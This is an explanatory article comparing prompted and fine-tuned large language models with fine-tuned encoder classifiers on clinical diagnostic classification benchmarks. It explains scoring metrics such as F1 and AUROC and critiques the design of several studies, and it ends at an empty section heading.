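# Large language models compared with fine-tuned classifiers for clinical diagnostic classification

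## What is being compared, and how is it scored?

Diagnostic classification assigns a patient's notes, measurements or images to one or more categories from a fixed list. The list can have as few as two entries (sepsis, no sepsis) or more than a thousand, as when a hospital records a stay using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the catalogue of codes that hospitals use for statistics and billing. In *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, Sakai and Lam (2026) trace text-classification software from hand-written rules and dictionaries, through statistical methods such as decision trees, to the neural networks of the past decade.

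After hand-written rules fell out of use, classifiers were usually trained on examples of the specific task, each labelled with the correct category. A large language model (LLM), a general-purpose model that generates text and takes its task from a written instruction, seems not to need such examples. A hospital can describe the categories in plain English, paste in a note and read the answer. Published results conflict on whether this approach is less accurate, and for which patients, partly because the studies use different tasks and scoring methods.

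### A fixed list or an open question

A model's label set is the list of categories it may assign. The answer may be yes or no, exactly one of several categories, or many categories at once. Hospital admissions usually fall into many categories. *MERLIN-DDx* (Frick, Fast and colleagues, 2026) used 10,400 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public, de-identified set of hospital records from Boston. It cut every ICD code to its first three characters, so that all forms of acute sinusitis became J01. The resulting label set had 1,157 codes, and the median patient had 12 of them.

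The information given to the model also matters. Frick and colleagues gave their models only what the hospital knew on arrival, and scored the answers against the discharge codes. *CliniBench* (Grundmann, Frick and colleagues, 2025) sets the same task on a much larger part of MIMIC-IV. Coding a finished discharge summary is easier, because the summary already contains the diagnosis. *ClinicRealm* (2024) compares the same kinds of model on predicting death, readmission or length of stay, which are outcomes rather than diagnoses. In the MIMIC-IV studies, the "correct" answer is whatever the hospital recorded. Frick and colleagues point out that billing practice partly shapes ICD codes, so a model can diagnose a patient correctly and still be marked wrong.

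Open-ended diagnosis is a different task, in which the model can name any disease in its own words. Recent news that AI outperforms doctors on hard cases is about this task. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and then gives a final diagnosis; it solved 83% of 304 hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were the best of the underlying models, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026).

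Scoring these answers takes judgement, since two physicians may word the same disease differently. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the preprint that preceded the *Science* paper, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) had a second LLM (OpenAI's o3) grade each answer from 1 to 5 against the published diagnosis. It used a rubric that physicians wrote, and a 4 or a 5 counted as correct. A 4 meant that the answer named the right disease but some secondary detail was missing or slightly wrong, and treatment would stay much the same. Physicians regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 human ones, and mostly agreed with its grades. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones.

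Classification is scored more strictly than this. If the record holds J18 (pneumonia with no organism specified) and the model assigns J15 (bacterial pneumonia), a rubric might accept the answer, but a classification score counts a false negative for J18 and a false positive for J15. The model also has to assign routine codes correctly, such as the code for long-term use of a medicine, which nobody would write up as a diagnostic puzzle. So a high score on the *Science* cases is weak evidence about how the same LLM would do on a fixed label set.

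Exam questions are a different task again, since each has its own short list of options that always includes the right answer. In KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King of Microsoft AI said that AI had become very good at getting full marks on these questions, but that real patients do not arrive with a neat summary.

### How each model reaches a label

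A fine-tuned classifier is a model trained on labelled cases to assign categories from a fixed set. For text, the standard choice is an encoder, a small language model of the BERT family that turns text into numbers. It is first trained to predict hidden words in large amounts of unlabelled text, then trained again, or fine-tuned, on labelled notes.

Software cuts the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder converts the tokens into a vector $h$, a list of several hundred numbers that stands for the whole note. A final layer holds a set of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each category $k$, and computes one score per category:

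$$s_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}}$$

The formula converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The classifier assigns category $k$ to the note if the score $s_k$ is at least the threshold $\tau_k$. When exactly one category applies, it usually picks the one with the highest score instead. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the final layer, and usually in the encoder too, until correct categories tend to score high and the rest low.

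Grundmann and colleagues illustrate this with a note that scores 0.95 for J01 (acute sinusitis), 0.41 for J32 (chronic sinusitis) and 0.10 for G23 (a group of brain disorders). With every threshold at 0.5, the model assigns only J01. Lowering the threshold for J32 to 0.4 adds that code without changing the model, so developers can tune thresholds after training. Grundmann and colleagues chose the threshold for each category that gave the best F1 (a measure defined below) on labelled notes kept out of training.

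An encoder cannot assign a category outside its list, and adding a category normally requires more labelled cases and more training. Many encoders can also process only a short stretch of text at a time. Grundmann and colleagues had to truncate notes to 512 tokens for such models, while the average note in their data was between 625 and 690 tokens long.

Gradient-boosted trees are the standard method for tables of measurements, with one row per patient and one column per item, such as age, heart rate or creatinine. XGBoost and LightGBM are the usual programs. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the columns (is creatinine above 2?), and each path through it ends in a number. The method starts from the base rate of the category and adds the trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors that the sum so far still makes:

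$$F(x) = F_0 + \eta \sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x)$$

Here $F_0$ is the starting value, $f_m(x)$ is the number that tree $m$ gives for patient $x$, and $\eta$ is a small factor that limits each tree's contribution. The same squeezing formula turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. For a disease that 5% of patients have, the starting value is −2.94. If the trees together add 2.1 for a patient, the total is −0.84 and the score is 0.30. A threshold then turns the score into a classification, as with the encoder. Trees need data in columns, so they can use a written note only after it has been converted to numbers.

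A prompted LLM works without labelled training cases for the task. It receives an instruction and the note, and generates an answer token by token. The instruction may contain no solved examples (zero-shot prompting) or a few (few-shot), and it may tell the model to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought). The next step is to map the generated text to a label. This is trivial with five categories, because the instruction lists them and a line of code checks which one the model returned. It is much harder with the 1,616 shortened codes in the largest ICD-10 portion of *CliniBench*, and LLMs often get exact ICD codes wrong.

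Grundmann and colleagues asked the LLMs for diagnoses in words. They used guided decoding, which blocks any next token that would break a required format, to force each answer into a machine-readable list of 20 short descriptions. A separate small language model matched each description to the official wording of an ICD code, and the program then shortened the codes and removed duplicates. An LLM that wrote "lung cancer", "lung carcinoma" and "cancer" used three of its 20 places and could end up with a single code. The final score does not distinguish medical mistakes from losses in the mapping, so such a study tests the mapping as well as the LLM.

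The last system compared is a fine-tuned LLM. Frick and colleagues started from Qwen3, a family of open-weight LLMs, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each training example paired an instruction and an admission note with a target answer, and training raised the probability that the model would generate that answer. For coding, the target answer was either the list of correct codes alone or a written chain of reasoning followed by the list. Three LLMs, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, generated the reasoning, and a program kept only the attempts whose conclusions agreed well enough with an online clinical encyclopedia or with the recorded codes.

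Unlike an encoder, a model trained in this way still writes text, which can be malformed. Frick and colleagues' models had to rank the likely diagnoses before predicting codes. Among those trained without reasoning, the smallest produced a validly formatted ranking in only about 21% of cases and the largest in about 46%. Replacing the LLM's text output with a scoring layer like the encoder's avoids this problem and makes the LLM, in effect, a larger fine-tuned classifier. Grundmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which this change improved results on admission notes.

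The term "LLM" can be confusing in this literature because some papers, including Sakai and Lam's review, apply it to BERT and its relatives. Sakai and Lam conclude from 65 studies that LLMs consistently outperform traditional machine learning on health care text. Fine-tuning was the main approach in 35 of those studies and prompting in 17. Many of the favorable results therefore came from fine-tuned encoders, and the overall conclusion does not establish that prompting outperforms traditional machine learning.

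### Recall, precision and F1

For any category $k$, three counts matter. True positives ($TP_k$) are cases of $k$ that the model assigns to $k$. False negatives ($FN_k$) are cases of $k$ that it misses, and false positives ($FP_k$) are other cases that it wrongly assigns to $k$. Then

$$\text{Recall}_k = \frac{TP_k}{TP_k + FN_k} \qquad \text{Precision}_k = \frac{TP_k}{TP_k + FP_k}$$

Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the model finds. Precision is the share of its assignments to the category that are correct. F1 combines them, and sits close to the lower of the two when they are far apart:

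$$F1_k = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision}_k \cdot \text{Recall}_k}{\text{Precision}_k + \text{Recall}_k} = \frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}$$

Accuracy is a simpler measure, the share of all cases that the model gets right. It is misleading when some categories are much more common than others. For example, a set of 1,000 notes, each with exactly one correct category, might have 900 in A, 80 in B and 20 in C.

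| Category | Notes | Model 1 finds | Recall | Model 2 finds | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 880 | 0.98 | 846 | 0.94 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 68 | 0.85 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| All | 1,000 | 944 | | 930 | |

Model 1 has the higher accuracy, 94.4% against 93.0%, yet it finds only 20% of the notes in category C, where model 2 finds 80%. Its lead comes entirely from the 34 extra notes it gets right in A, which outnumber the 8 it loses in B and the 12 it loses in C. Macro recall, the plain average of the three recalls, gives each category the same weight whatever its size:

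$$\text{Model 1: } \frac{0.978 + 0.75 + 0.20}{3} = 0.64 \qquad \text{Model 2: } \frac{0.94 + 0.85 + 0.80}{3} = 0.86$$

By this measure model 2 is clearly ahead. A model that assigned every note to class A would reach 90% accuracy but a macro recall of 0.33.

Recall also has a weakness, because a model can raise its recall for C by assigning C too readily. The table does not show where the wrong notes went, so suppose that model 1 assigned 912 notes to A, 83 to B and 5 to C, while model 2 assigned 856, 100 and 44. Model 1 is right in 4 of its 5 assignments to C, a precision of 0.80, and model 2 is right in 16 of 44, or 0.36. Model 2 still has the better F1 for C (0.50 against 0.32) and the better macro-F1, the average of the three F1 scores, but the gap has shrunk to 0.74 against 0.68. Whether finding 12 more true cases justifies 28 false alarms depends on how harmful the disease is when missed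 and how much the follow-up test costs.

Twenty notes are also too few to estimate recall precisely. The 95% confidence interval around a recall of 16 in 20 runs from roughly 58% to 92%. Macro averages give such a category as much weight as one with 900 notes, so the noise in its score carries over into the average.

### Micro and macro averages

Micro-F1 pools the counts of all categories before it computes anything, while macro-F1 computes F1 for each of the $K$ categories and then averages:

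$$\text{Micro-F1} = \frac{2\sum_k TP_k}{2\sum_k TP_k + \sum_k FP_k + \sum_k FN_k} \qquad \text{Macro-F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F1_k$$

When every case has exactly one category and the model assigns exactly one, each error counts as a false negative for the correct category and a false positive for the assigned one, so micro-F1 equals accuracy. The two differ when patients have several codes, but micro-F1, like accuracy, still gives more weight to common categories.

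The choice between micro-F1 and macro-F1 can reverse a ranking on real records. Frick and colleagues report both on a scale of 0 to 100. Their smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters and trained on the correct codes alone, reached a micro-F1 of 33.4. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an LLM more than a hundred times larger with no training on the task, reached 29.7. The small model's macro-F1 was only 3.5, compared with 11.8 for the large one. The 153 most frequent codes made up 82.8% of all code occurrences in the training data, so a model could score well on micro-F1 by learning those. The small model's F1 rounded to 0.0 on codes with fewer than ten training cases. Frick and colleagues chose macro-F1 as their main measure for this reason, and it is the better choice for a question about rare diseases.

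Macro-F1 depends on which categories are included in the average. Frick and colleagues included the 830 codes that occur in their test cases and ignored predictions of any other code. Counting those predictions as errors would have lowered the scores by up to 3.1 points. Macro-F1 also can't be calculated from average precision and average recall alone. If one category has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.1, and another has a recall of 0.1 and a precision of 1.0, both averages are 0.55. But each category has an F1 of 0.18, so the macro-F1 is also 0.18.

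The number of answers a study allows also affects the scores. Grundmann and colleagues scored up to 20 codes per patient for every model, to hold encoders and LLMs to the same limit. If a patient has ten recorded codes, a full list of 20 can reach a precision of at most 0.5, and the highest possible precision over their whole test set was 0.56. Under this rule, tuning the thresholds of GatorTronS, an encoder with 345 million parameters, raised its macro-F1 on hospital-wide admissions from 18.5 to 26.0. But the share of patients whose main diagnosis appeared in its list fell from 81% to 65%, so tuning is more useful for finding rare codes than for getting the main diagnosis on the list.

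### AUROC

All the measures so far need a decision for each case. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs only scores. The curve plots recall against the share of negative cases that the model wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

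$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Random guessing gives an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.5, and ranking every positive case above every negative one gives 1. With many categories, researchers usually compute the AUROC for each one and average the results. Encoders and boosted trees already output the scores needed for this calculation. A prompted LLM that answers with only a label does not, so a study has to prompt it for a number or read its token probabilities to compute a full curve.

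AUROC does not depend on how common a category is, which makes it useful for comparing hospitals but risky for judging rare categories. Category C, for example, has 20 notes among 1,000. A model with an AUROC of about 0.9 might, at some threshold, find 16 of those 20 but also flag 5% of the other 980, or 49 notes, so about three in four of its alarms would be false. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

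## Which does better on clinical notes?

The two largest comparisons on hospital notes have opposite results. *CliniBench* found that fine-tuned encoders beat prompted LLMs at predicting the diagnoses on a patient's discharge record, while *ClinicRealm* found the reverse for predicting death and readmission. Both benchmarks use notes from the same Boston hospital, and the best encoder in each is a GatorTron model. The results seem to differ mostly because of the tasks and how much text each model received.

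### Predicting discharge diagnoses

Grundmann and colleagues made their admission notes from discharge summaries. They kept the sections a doctor could have written on the day of arrival, such as the chief complaint, history, current medicines and first physical examination, and dropped test results, the account of the hospital stay and the discharge diagnosis. They then trained three encoders on about 186,000 of these notes from the hospital-wide data, which come in separate sets for ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes.

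Twelve LLMs were tested zero-shot, meaning without any training cases. They were open-weight models from 2024 or earlier: Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, Mistral Nemo and Qwen2, some in two sizes, and each with and without instruction tuning (extra training to follow written instructions). The table compares the three that did best on main diagnosis with the encoders at their default settings. Each figure averages the two hospital-wide test sets, which together hold about 56,000 notes.

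| Model | Main diagnosis among its 20 codes | Macro recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTronS (encoder, 345 million parameters) | 80.9% | 30.5 | 18.5 |
| BioMedBERT (encoder, 110 million) | 78.2% | 30.7 | 14.6 |
| M2-BERT (encoder, 80 million) | 60.8% | 14.9 | 4.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (LLM, 7 billion) | 54.1% | 26.5 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (LLM, 70 billion) | 52.2% | 23.0 | 11.3 |
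| Qwen2-72B-Instruct (LLM, 72 billion) | 51.6% | 27.2 | 13.1 |

GatorTronS, the best encoder, included the main diagnosis in its list for 81% of patients, and the best LLM did so for 54%. Pooling the codes of five random training patients captures the main diagnosis about 24% of the time, so the best LLM improved on that baseline by roughly half as much as GatorTronS did. The gap in macro recall is much smaller because LLMs do comparatively well on infrequent codes.

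The encoders outperformed the LLMs even though GatorTronS and BioMedBERT received only the first 512 tokens of each note, while the LLMs received all of it. Truncation therefore can't explain the encoders' lead and may have reduced it. M2-BERT could process much longer notes but scored lowest of the three encoders. However, it is also the smallest and, unlike the other two, had no medical pretraining, so its score is poor evidence about the value of the missing text.

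Some of the LLMs' deficit comes from the set-up. The zero-shot prompt asked for a list of possible diagnoses and did not mention discharge codes. A physician given that prompt would probably list candidate explanations for the patient's symptoms and leave out old conditions and routine codes that the hospital also records. Grundmann and colleagues could not add the label set to the prompt because, by their count, the ICD-9 descriptions take about 168,000 tokens and the ICD-10 descriptions about 1.4 million, both more than any of their models could accept. After mapping and deduplication, every LLM averaged fewer than 20 codes per patient.

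These handicaps should matter most for the routine codes. But the encoders' lead is largest on the main reason for a hospital stay, which a list of possible diagnoses ought to contain. Errors in mapping words to codes could account for part of that 27-point lead, but probably not most of it.

The 81% may overstate how well an encoder would do at the bedside. Grundmann and colleagues kept the section headed "Major Surgical or Invasive Procedure", which in a discharge summary can list operations from the stay itself. A gallbladder removal, for example, reveals much about the diagnosis. The history also comes from a document that a doctor finished after the diagnosis was known. Every model had the same text, so these clues do not obviously favor either side, although an encoder trained on 186,000 examples has more opportunity to learn which operation goes with which code.

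### Predicting death and readmission

The published version of *ClinicRealm* (April 2026) adds newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to those in an earlier preprint. The researchers trained encoders on the notes of 8,750 patients and tested all models on another 200. The LLMs got no training cases for these tasks and had to write out their reasoning before giving a probability.

*ClinicRealm* reports three experiments on clinical notes. One predicted death in hospital from notes that doctors and nurses wrote in the first 24 hours of a stay, using MIMIC-III (an older release of the Boston records). The other two used MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, one to identify patients who had died and the other to predict readmission within 30 days. The table gives AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100. GatorTron's two figures for discharge summaries come from the preprint, and the rest come from the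 published version.

| Notes and outcome | Positive cases among 200 patients | Fine-tuned GatorTron | GPT-5 | Best LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours, death | 20 | 88.0 | 89.8 | 90.8 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Discharge summary, death | 17 | 91.5 | 97.6 | 97.9 (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Discharge summary, readmission | 53 | 76.0 | 86.3 | 87.6 (o3-mini-high) |

The near-perfect scores for death measure how well a model can work out from a discharge summary that the patient died, not how well it can predict death. A doctor writes the summary after the stay has ended, when the outcome is known. The researchers deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased", but a summary can still describe a decision to stop treatment, or contain no follow-up appointments. *ClinicRealm* acknowledges this leak and calls the task document classification. The test is fair for that purpose, but a hospital can't use the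 results as a warning.

GPT-5's lead over GatorTron falls from about 6 points to about 2 with notes from the first 24 hours, which contain no such clues. The two experiments use different patients, so the leak may not explain the whole drop. But of the two experiments on predicting death, only the 24-hour one resembles diagnosis on arrival, and its result is close to a tie.

*ClinicRealm* describes DeepSeek-R1's 2.8-point lead in that experiment as a significant improvement, but the test set is too small to support this. AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient who died and one who survived, in which the model ranks the patient who died as higher risk. With 20 deaths and 180 survivors, there are 3,600 pairs, and each patient who died is in 180 of them, or 5%. Moving one of these patients from the top of a model's ranking to the bottom would therefore lower its AUROC by 5 points,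 almost twice the lead. DeepSeek-R1 was also the best of several LLMs tested on these same 200 patients, and the top score in a group is usually partly due to luck.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) gives another reason to doubt the discharge-summary results. It tracks precision as the threshold falls and recall rises, and is more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when an outcome is rare. For death, the *ClinicRealm* preprint reports an AUPRC of 71.4 for GatorTron and 71.7 for o3-mini-high, with standard deviations of about 9 and 10. So even on the leaky task, the LLM with the highest AUPRC was no better than the encoder at placing patients who had died at the top of the ranking, and its AUROC advantage must come from further down.

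The difference in input length between encoders and LLMs was far larger than in *CliniBench*. Encoders received 512 tokens, while prompted LLMs received up to 8,192. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) found a median length of 1,553 words in a random sample of 200 MIMIC-IV discharge notes. An encoder limited to 512 tokens would get less than the first third of such a note. That part describes the patient's arrival, while the course of the stay, the condition at discharge and the follow-up plans come later. Even Clinical-Longformer, which can handle 4,096 tokens, got only 512. The LLMs might still do better if both received the same text, but this comparison can't show whether their advantage came from the model or the longer input.

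However, GatorTron and two of the other encoders had already been pretrained on MIMIC-III notes before they were trained to predict death. *ClinicRealm* therefore treats their scores in the 24-hour experiment as an optimistic upper bound for encoders.

Readmission is the LLMs' best result. A hospital would already have the discharge summary when making the prediction, there are 53 positive cases, and the LLMs lead by about 11 points. This time an LLM also leads on AUPRC, with o3-mini-high at 75.5 and GatorTron at 59.0 in the preprint. The encoders' short input is an obvious handicap here too, since plans for care at home are near the end of the summary.

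The discharge summaries may also reveal some of the readmission labels. The 53 readmitted and 147 other patients add up to all 200 test patients, so they must include the 17 who died in hospital. *ClinicRealm* counts a death within 30 days after discharge as a readmission. If it also counts those 17 deaths, nearly a third of the positive cases are patients whose summaries describe how they died. This could explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.6 for death but only 58.2 for readmission in the preprint. A model would score about 58 for readmission if it ranked everyone else well but put the 17 dead patients last because they could not return to hospital. This is a guess from the counts, and the original labels would settle it.

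Clinicians also had less confidence in the reasoning on this task. Five of them rated the best LLM's explanations from 1 to 5, for 25 cases per task. The mean rating for accuracy and safety was 4.3 for predicting death from discharge summaries and 2.8 for predicting readmission. Across the 100 cases they reviewed, half from notes and half from tables of measurements, the LLMs had wrongly flagged 60 patients and missed one, which can happen even when the AUROC is good.

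### Why the benchmarks disagree

An LLM can use general knowledge to judge whether a patient is in danger of dying, because that danger means much the same in every hospital and a great deal of published medicine is about it. The choice among some 1,600 discharge codes depends partly on a particular hospital's habits. An encoder can learn those habits from past records, but a zero-shot LLM has no access to them. The LLMs in *ClinicRealm* also had to produce only one number, so they couldn't lose points by mapping words to the wrong codes.

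The age of the models explains less than it seems to. Grundmann and colleagues tested no commercial LLMs because of the license on the hospital data, while *ClinicRealm* ran GPT-5 on the same kind of data through a secured cloud service. A current model would very likely beat Llama 3.1 at predicting discharge codes, but within *CliniBench*, size made little difference. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 scored 47.5% on the main diagnosis with 8 billion parameters and 52.2% with 70 billion, and the best LLM had 7 billion. In Frick and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3, a slightly later model, also trailed a tiny trained model on micro-F1, though it was ahead on macro-F1.

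Even a small LLM beat the encoders on discharge summaries. In the *ClinicRealm* preprint, Gemma 3 with only 4 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a laptop, scored 96.6 for death and 85.2 for readmission. It beat GatorTron on both, as well as GPT-4o, a much stronger model in general, which scored 94.0 and 75.9. Since such a small model did this well, the LLMs' advantage is more likely to come from the task and the longer input than from a recent leap in medical ability.

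The two benchmarks conflict less than their headline results suggest. *CliniBench* is strong evidence that a trained encoder beats a 2024 open-weight LLM at predicting one hospital's discharge codes when the hospital has many thousands of labelled notes. The test set is too large for chance to explain the result, but we don't know how a 2026 LLM would do on the same task. *ClinicRealm* shows that an LLM without any training cases can roughly match a trained encoder at predicting death from early notes, which is useful for a hospital that has no labelled data. It does not show that LLMs have overtaken encoders at diagnosis, because none of its outcomes is a diagnosis.

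### Reading a diagnosis that the note states

Studies of clinical notes often treat three different tasks as one. In many applications, the diagnosis is already in the text and the model only has to find it. In others, the diagnosis is clear, but the model has to assign it to a category that a hospital or research group has defined for its own purposes. The third and hardest task is predicting a diagnosis that nobody has made yet.

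Mukherjee and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tested how well 46 LLMs could find diagnoses that were stated or strongly implied in clinical notes. They used 180 admission notes from the NIH's own hospital and 200 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, and asked each model whether each patient had each of 29 conditions, such as diabetes, depression or liver disease. Each question was a separate prompt, making 11,020 prompts per model. The study came out in November 2026, but its best models date from 2024, so its results are best read as a record of how LLMs performed at that time.

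Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had the highest micro-F1, at 72.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 72.2 and GPT-4o 70.7, but these differences are too small to matter. Llama 3.3 found 76% of the conditions that the human readers had marked, and 70% of its positive answers were correct. The smallest models did poorly. Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters evidently answered yes to nearly every question, since its recall was 100% and its precision was 15%, the same as the share of all questions whose correct answer was yes.

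The results by condition suggest that poor reading only partly explains the disappointing F1 in the low seventies. The Claude and GPT models had F1 scores of about 93 on hypertension, and on HIV infection they agreed with the human readers about all 12 patients. Notes state these conditions outright and leave little to interpret. More interpretation is needed for "other neurologic disorders" and for "fluid and electrolyte disorders", where a reader has to decide whether one slightly low sodium result is enough to count.

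The human labels also look inconsistent. A medical student labelled the NIH notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the Boston notes, under a senior radiologist who checked samples. The student marked peptic ulcer disease without bleeding in 8 of 180 patients, and the resident marked it in 47 of 200. For anemia from blood loss, the counts were 1 and 53. The patients and types of note differ, so some of the difference is real, but it is at least as plausible that the two readers understood the categories differently. They labelled no notes in common, so their agreement is unknown. When a model's label differs from the human one, the model may have misread the note or applied a stricter definition.

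A more recent study, *Decoding Complications* (Asperger, Weller and colleagues, 2026), had much better results. It used entries from a German registry of stroke patients whose doctors had removed a clot through a catheter. The registry has tick boxes for common complications and free-text fields for everything else. The 9,146 usable entries are short, mostly in abbreviated German, and often mention several problems. The researchers drew up 89 categories with the help of an LLM, then had ten LLMs assign them to the entries. The software allowed only valid categories as output.

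On 1,000 entries, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 88.9, Gemini 3.1 Pro 88.5, and Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, 87.2. The models can evidently handle 89 categories when they are given the full list and the entry names the problem. This task is much easier than *CliniBench* because a doctor has already written, for example, "pneumonia" or its abbreviation, and the model has to recognize it.

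The scores are somewhat inflated because the people who made the reference labels could see a model's answers. A neurology resident labelled the 1,000 entries with GPT-5.2's suggestions on screen, and a senior neurologist later reviewed them with model labels in view. With an improved prompt, GPT-5.4's best score on these entries was 92.4 against the reviewed labels and 88.3 against the resident's original labels.

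Asperger and colleagues then ran a cleaner test on 300 new entries. Two clinicians labelled each entry independently, then saw GPT-5.4's label before agreeing on a joint label. GPT-5.4 scored 96.5 against the joint labels and Qwen 3.5 scored 90.5. On the earlier 1,000 entries, with the same improved prompt, the two models had been 1.4 points apart. The gap may have grown partly because the clinicians saw GPT-5.4's labels but not Qwen's.

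Neither study trained a classifier for comparison. Asperger and colleagues did try clustering, which groups similar entries without any labels, and it failed to separate the complications. That result doesn't show how an encoder trained on labelled entries would perform. There is good evidence that a current LLM can read stated diagnoses with no training cases, but these studies don't show whether a fine-tuned encoder would do it better.

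### Applying a local definition

The stroke registry also shows that local definitions can cause errors and that a prompt can help. Some of its categories are broader than their names. "Myocardial infarction" includes a raised troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) without a diagnosis of a heart attack, and "infection" includes raised inflammation markers alone. A model with general medical knowledge but no access to the registry's rules could reasonably omit such entries.

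With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 95.3% and a recall of 83.3%, which means it missed one label in six. Asperger and colleagues then wrote a second prompt with rules for clinical inference, a dictionary of the registry's abbreviations and guidance on the levels of the category tree. Recall rose to 92.9%, precision fell to 91.9%, and F1 went from 88.9 to 92.4. Qwen 3.5 gained a similar amount. Apparently GPT-5.4 could already recognize most of the labels it had missed, but lacked the instructions to assign them.

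The researchers wrote and tested the second prompt on the same 1,000 entries, so some of the gain could come from fitting the prompt to those entries. The strong score on the 300 new entries suggests that much of the gain carries over, though the reservation about visible labels still applies.

A trained classifier learns a local definition from examples instead. *Cancer Diagnosis Categorization in Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, by Hashtarkhani, Rashid and colleagues, compared the two approaches directly on this kind of task. Two cancer specialists in Tennessee defined 14 categories for a project on interruptions to radiation therapy. They put all benign tumors in one category and all metastases (cancers that have spread) in another, regardless of where in the body they were. The data were 326 descriptions of ICD codes and 436 free-text diagnoses, some as short as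 "left RMT".

The encoder was BioBERT, which was pretrained on biomedical papers. The LLMs were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 1.5, all released before 2025. On ICD descriptions, BioBERT and GPT-4o both had an accuracy of 90.8%. On free text, BioBERT's accuracy was 81.6% and GPT-4o's was 81.9%. Their F1 scores differed more. BioBERT was slightly ahead on ICD descriptions (84.2 against 81.2), and GPT-4o was ahead on free text (71.8 against 61.5). The 95% confidence intervals overlap in both cases. On free text, they were 53 to 69 for BioBERT and 62 to 78 for GPT-4o. The paper's discussion gives much higher F1 scores for free text, but these contradict its results table.

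This is weak evidence for either side. Hashtarkhani and colleagues report how long they trained BioBERT but do not describe splitting the entries into training and test sets. If they tested BioBERT on entries it had learned from, its scores are too high. If they held some entries back, BioBERT had at most a few hundred short training examples for 14 categories, and more would probably have helped.

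On free text, GPT-4o's most common mistake was to label metastasis as lung or thoracic cancer, which it did 14 times. The prompt contained the specialists' rule for benign tumors but not their rule for metastasis. It also included an instruction to choose the closest category when several applied, and "lung" is a reasonable choice for a lung cancer that has spread. BioBERT was trained on the specialists' labels, and neither of its two most common mistakes on free text involved missing a metastasis.

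However, putting a rule in the prompt did not always work. GPT-4o was instructed to label benign tumors as benign but still assigned ten of them to the central nervous system. BioBERT made the same mistake six times. Hashtarkhani and colleagues point out that the description of a benign tumor often lacks the word "benign", so the model has to identify the growth as harmless from its type.

All the models also had trouble with entries such as "right" or "pelvis", which give so little information that the specialists had marked them as unknown. The LLMs and BioBERT often chose a specific cancer anyway.

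### Medical tuning is not training on the task

Several developers offer LLMs with extra training on medical text or medical exam questions, but this training does not necessarily give them the advantages of a fine-tuned classifier. The stroke registry study tested MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open-weight Gemma models, and Qwen 3.5, both with 27 billion parameters. With the same prompt, MedGemma scored 64.4 and Qwen 3.5 scored 87.2.

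Asperger and colleagues suggest that the task needed more than medical vocabulary, because the model had to follow detailed instructions, handle a mixture of languages and assign several labels at once. MedGemma and Qwen 3.5 also belong to different families and generations, so medical tuning can't explain all of MedGemma's 23-point deficit. Still, the deficit shows that you can't judge how well a model will classify notes by whether it is labelled medical.

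The *ClinicRealm* preprint allows a closer comparison. It tested Qwen2.5-7B, a version of that model further trained on medical exam questions (HuatuoGPT-o1-7B), and another medically tuned model, OpenBioLLM-8B. It tested each model first with a prompt alone and then after training on labelled notes for the specific outcome. The figures are AUROC on discharge summaries.

| Model | Death, prompted | Death, trained on the task | Readmission, prompted | Readmission, trained on the task |
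|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 88.4 | 89.0 | 77.3 | 75.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (medical) | 83.8 | 88.2 | 67.3 | 77.8 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 65.7 | 80.9 | 58.5 | 77.2 |

When prompted, the medical version of Qwen did worse than the general one, by 5 points for death and 10 points for readmission. Each score has a standard deviation of roughly 4 or 5 points, so the difference for death could be chance, and the difference for readmission is less likely to be. After training on the task, the two versions were about equal. OpenBioLLM gained 15 points or more on both outcomes from training on the task.

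The older medical models BioGPT and Meditron did even worse. They mostly failed to give a usable answer to the prompt, and the researchers left them out of the prompted comparison. They probably failed because training on medical papers and exam questions teaches facts but can weaken a model's ability to follow an unfamiliar instruction. Training on labelled notes teaches a model which notes belong in which category at this hospital.

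### What the systematic review counted

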